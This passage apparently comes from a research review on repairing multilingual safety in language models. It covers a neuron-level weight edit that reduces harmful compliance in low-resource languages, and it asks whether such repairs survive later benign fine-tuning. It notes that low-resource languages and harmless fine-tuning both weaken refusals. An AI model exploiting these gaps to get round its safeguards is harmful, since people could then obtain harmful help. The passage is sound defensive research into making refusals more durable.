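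Liang and colleagues calculate a small change to the weights instead of training the model. They identify neurons whose activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and find that low-resource languages share fewer of these neurons with English. The edit brings activations for harmful requests in those languages closer to the English ones, while limiting changes for harmless requests. In tests on eight languages and the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the team reports substantially lower compliance with harmful requests in low-resource languages, with little loss of reasoning ability. Like self-distillation, this method needs a model that already refuses well in English.

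### Fine-tuning a repaired model again

None of these studies reports fine-tuning a repaired model on new, unrelated data and then retesting it in several languages. The template method's DPO stage came after supervised fine-tuning, but it was further safety training. The modified version of GRPO that Sabbaghi and colleagues designed to survive later fine-tuning was retested after fine-tuning on new, unrelated data, but only in English.

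Low compliance with harmful requests just after a repair is weak evidence that the repair will last. Released models also refuse reliably in English until fine-tuning on harmless data weakens their refusals, and refusals in Zulu or Yoruba that depend on a recent repair could be even easier to lose. But training a model to refuse in 44 languages might instead make refusal harder to remove in any one of them.

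A direct test would apply the same harmless fine-tuning to the released and repaired versions of a model, with several random seeds. It would then measure compliance, over-refusal and unclear answers in English, in the fine-tuning language and in languages that neither the repair nor the fine-tuning covered. The final rates would matter as well as the changes, because a repaired model whose compliance rate rose from 1% to 11% would still be safer than an original whose rate rose from 10% to 20%.
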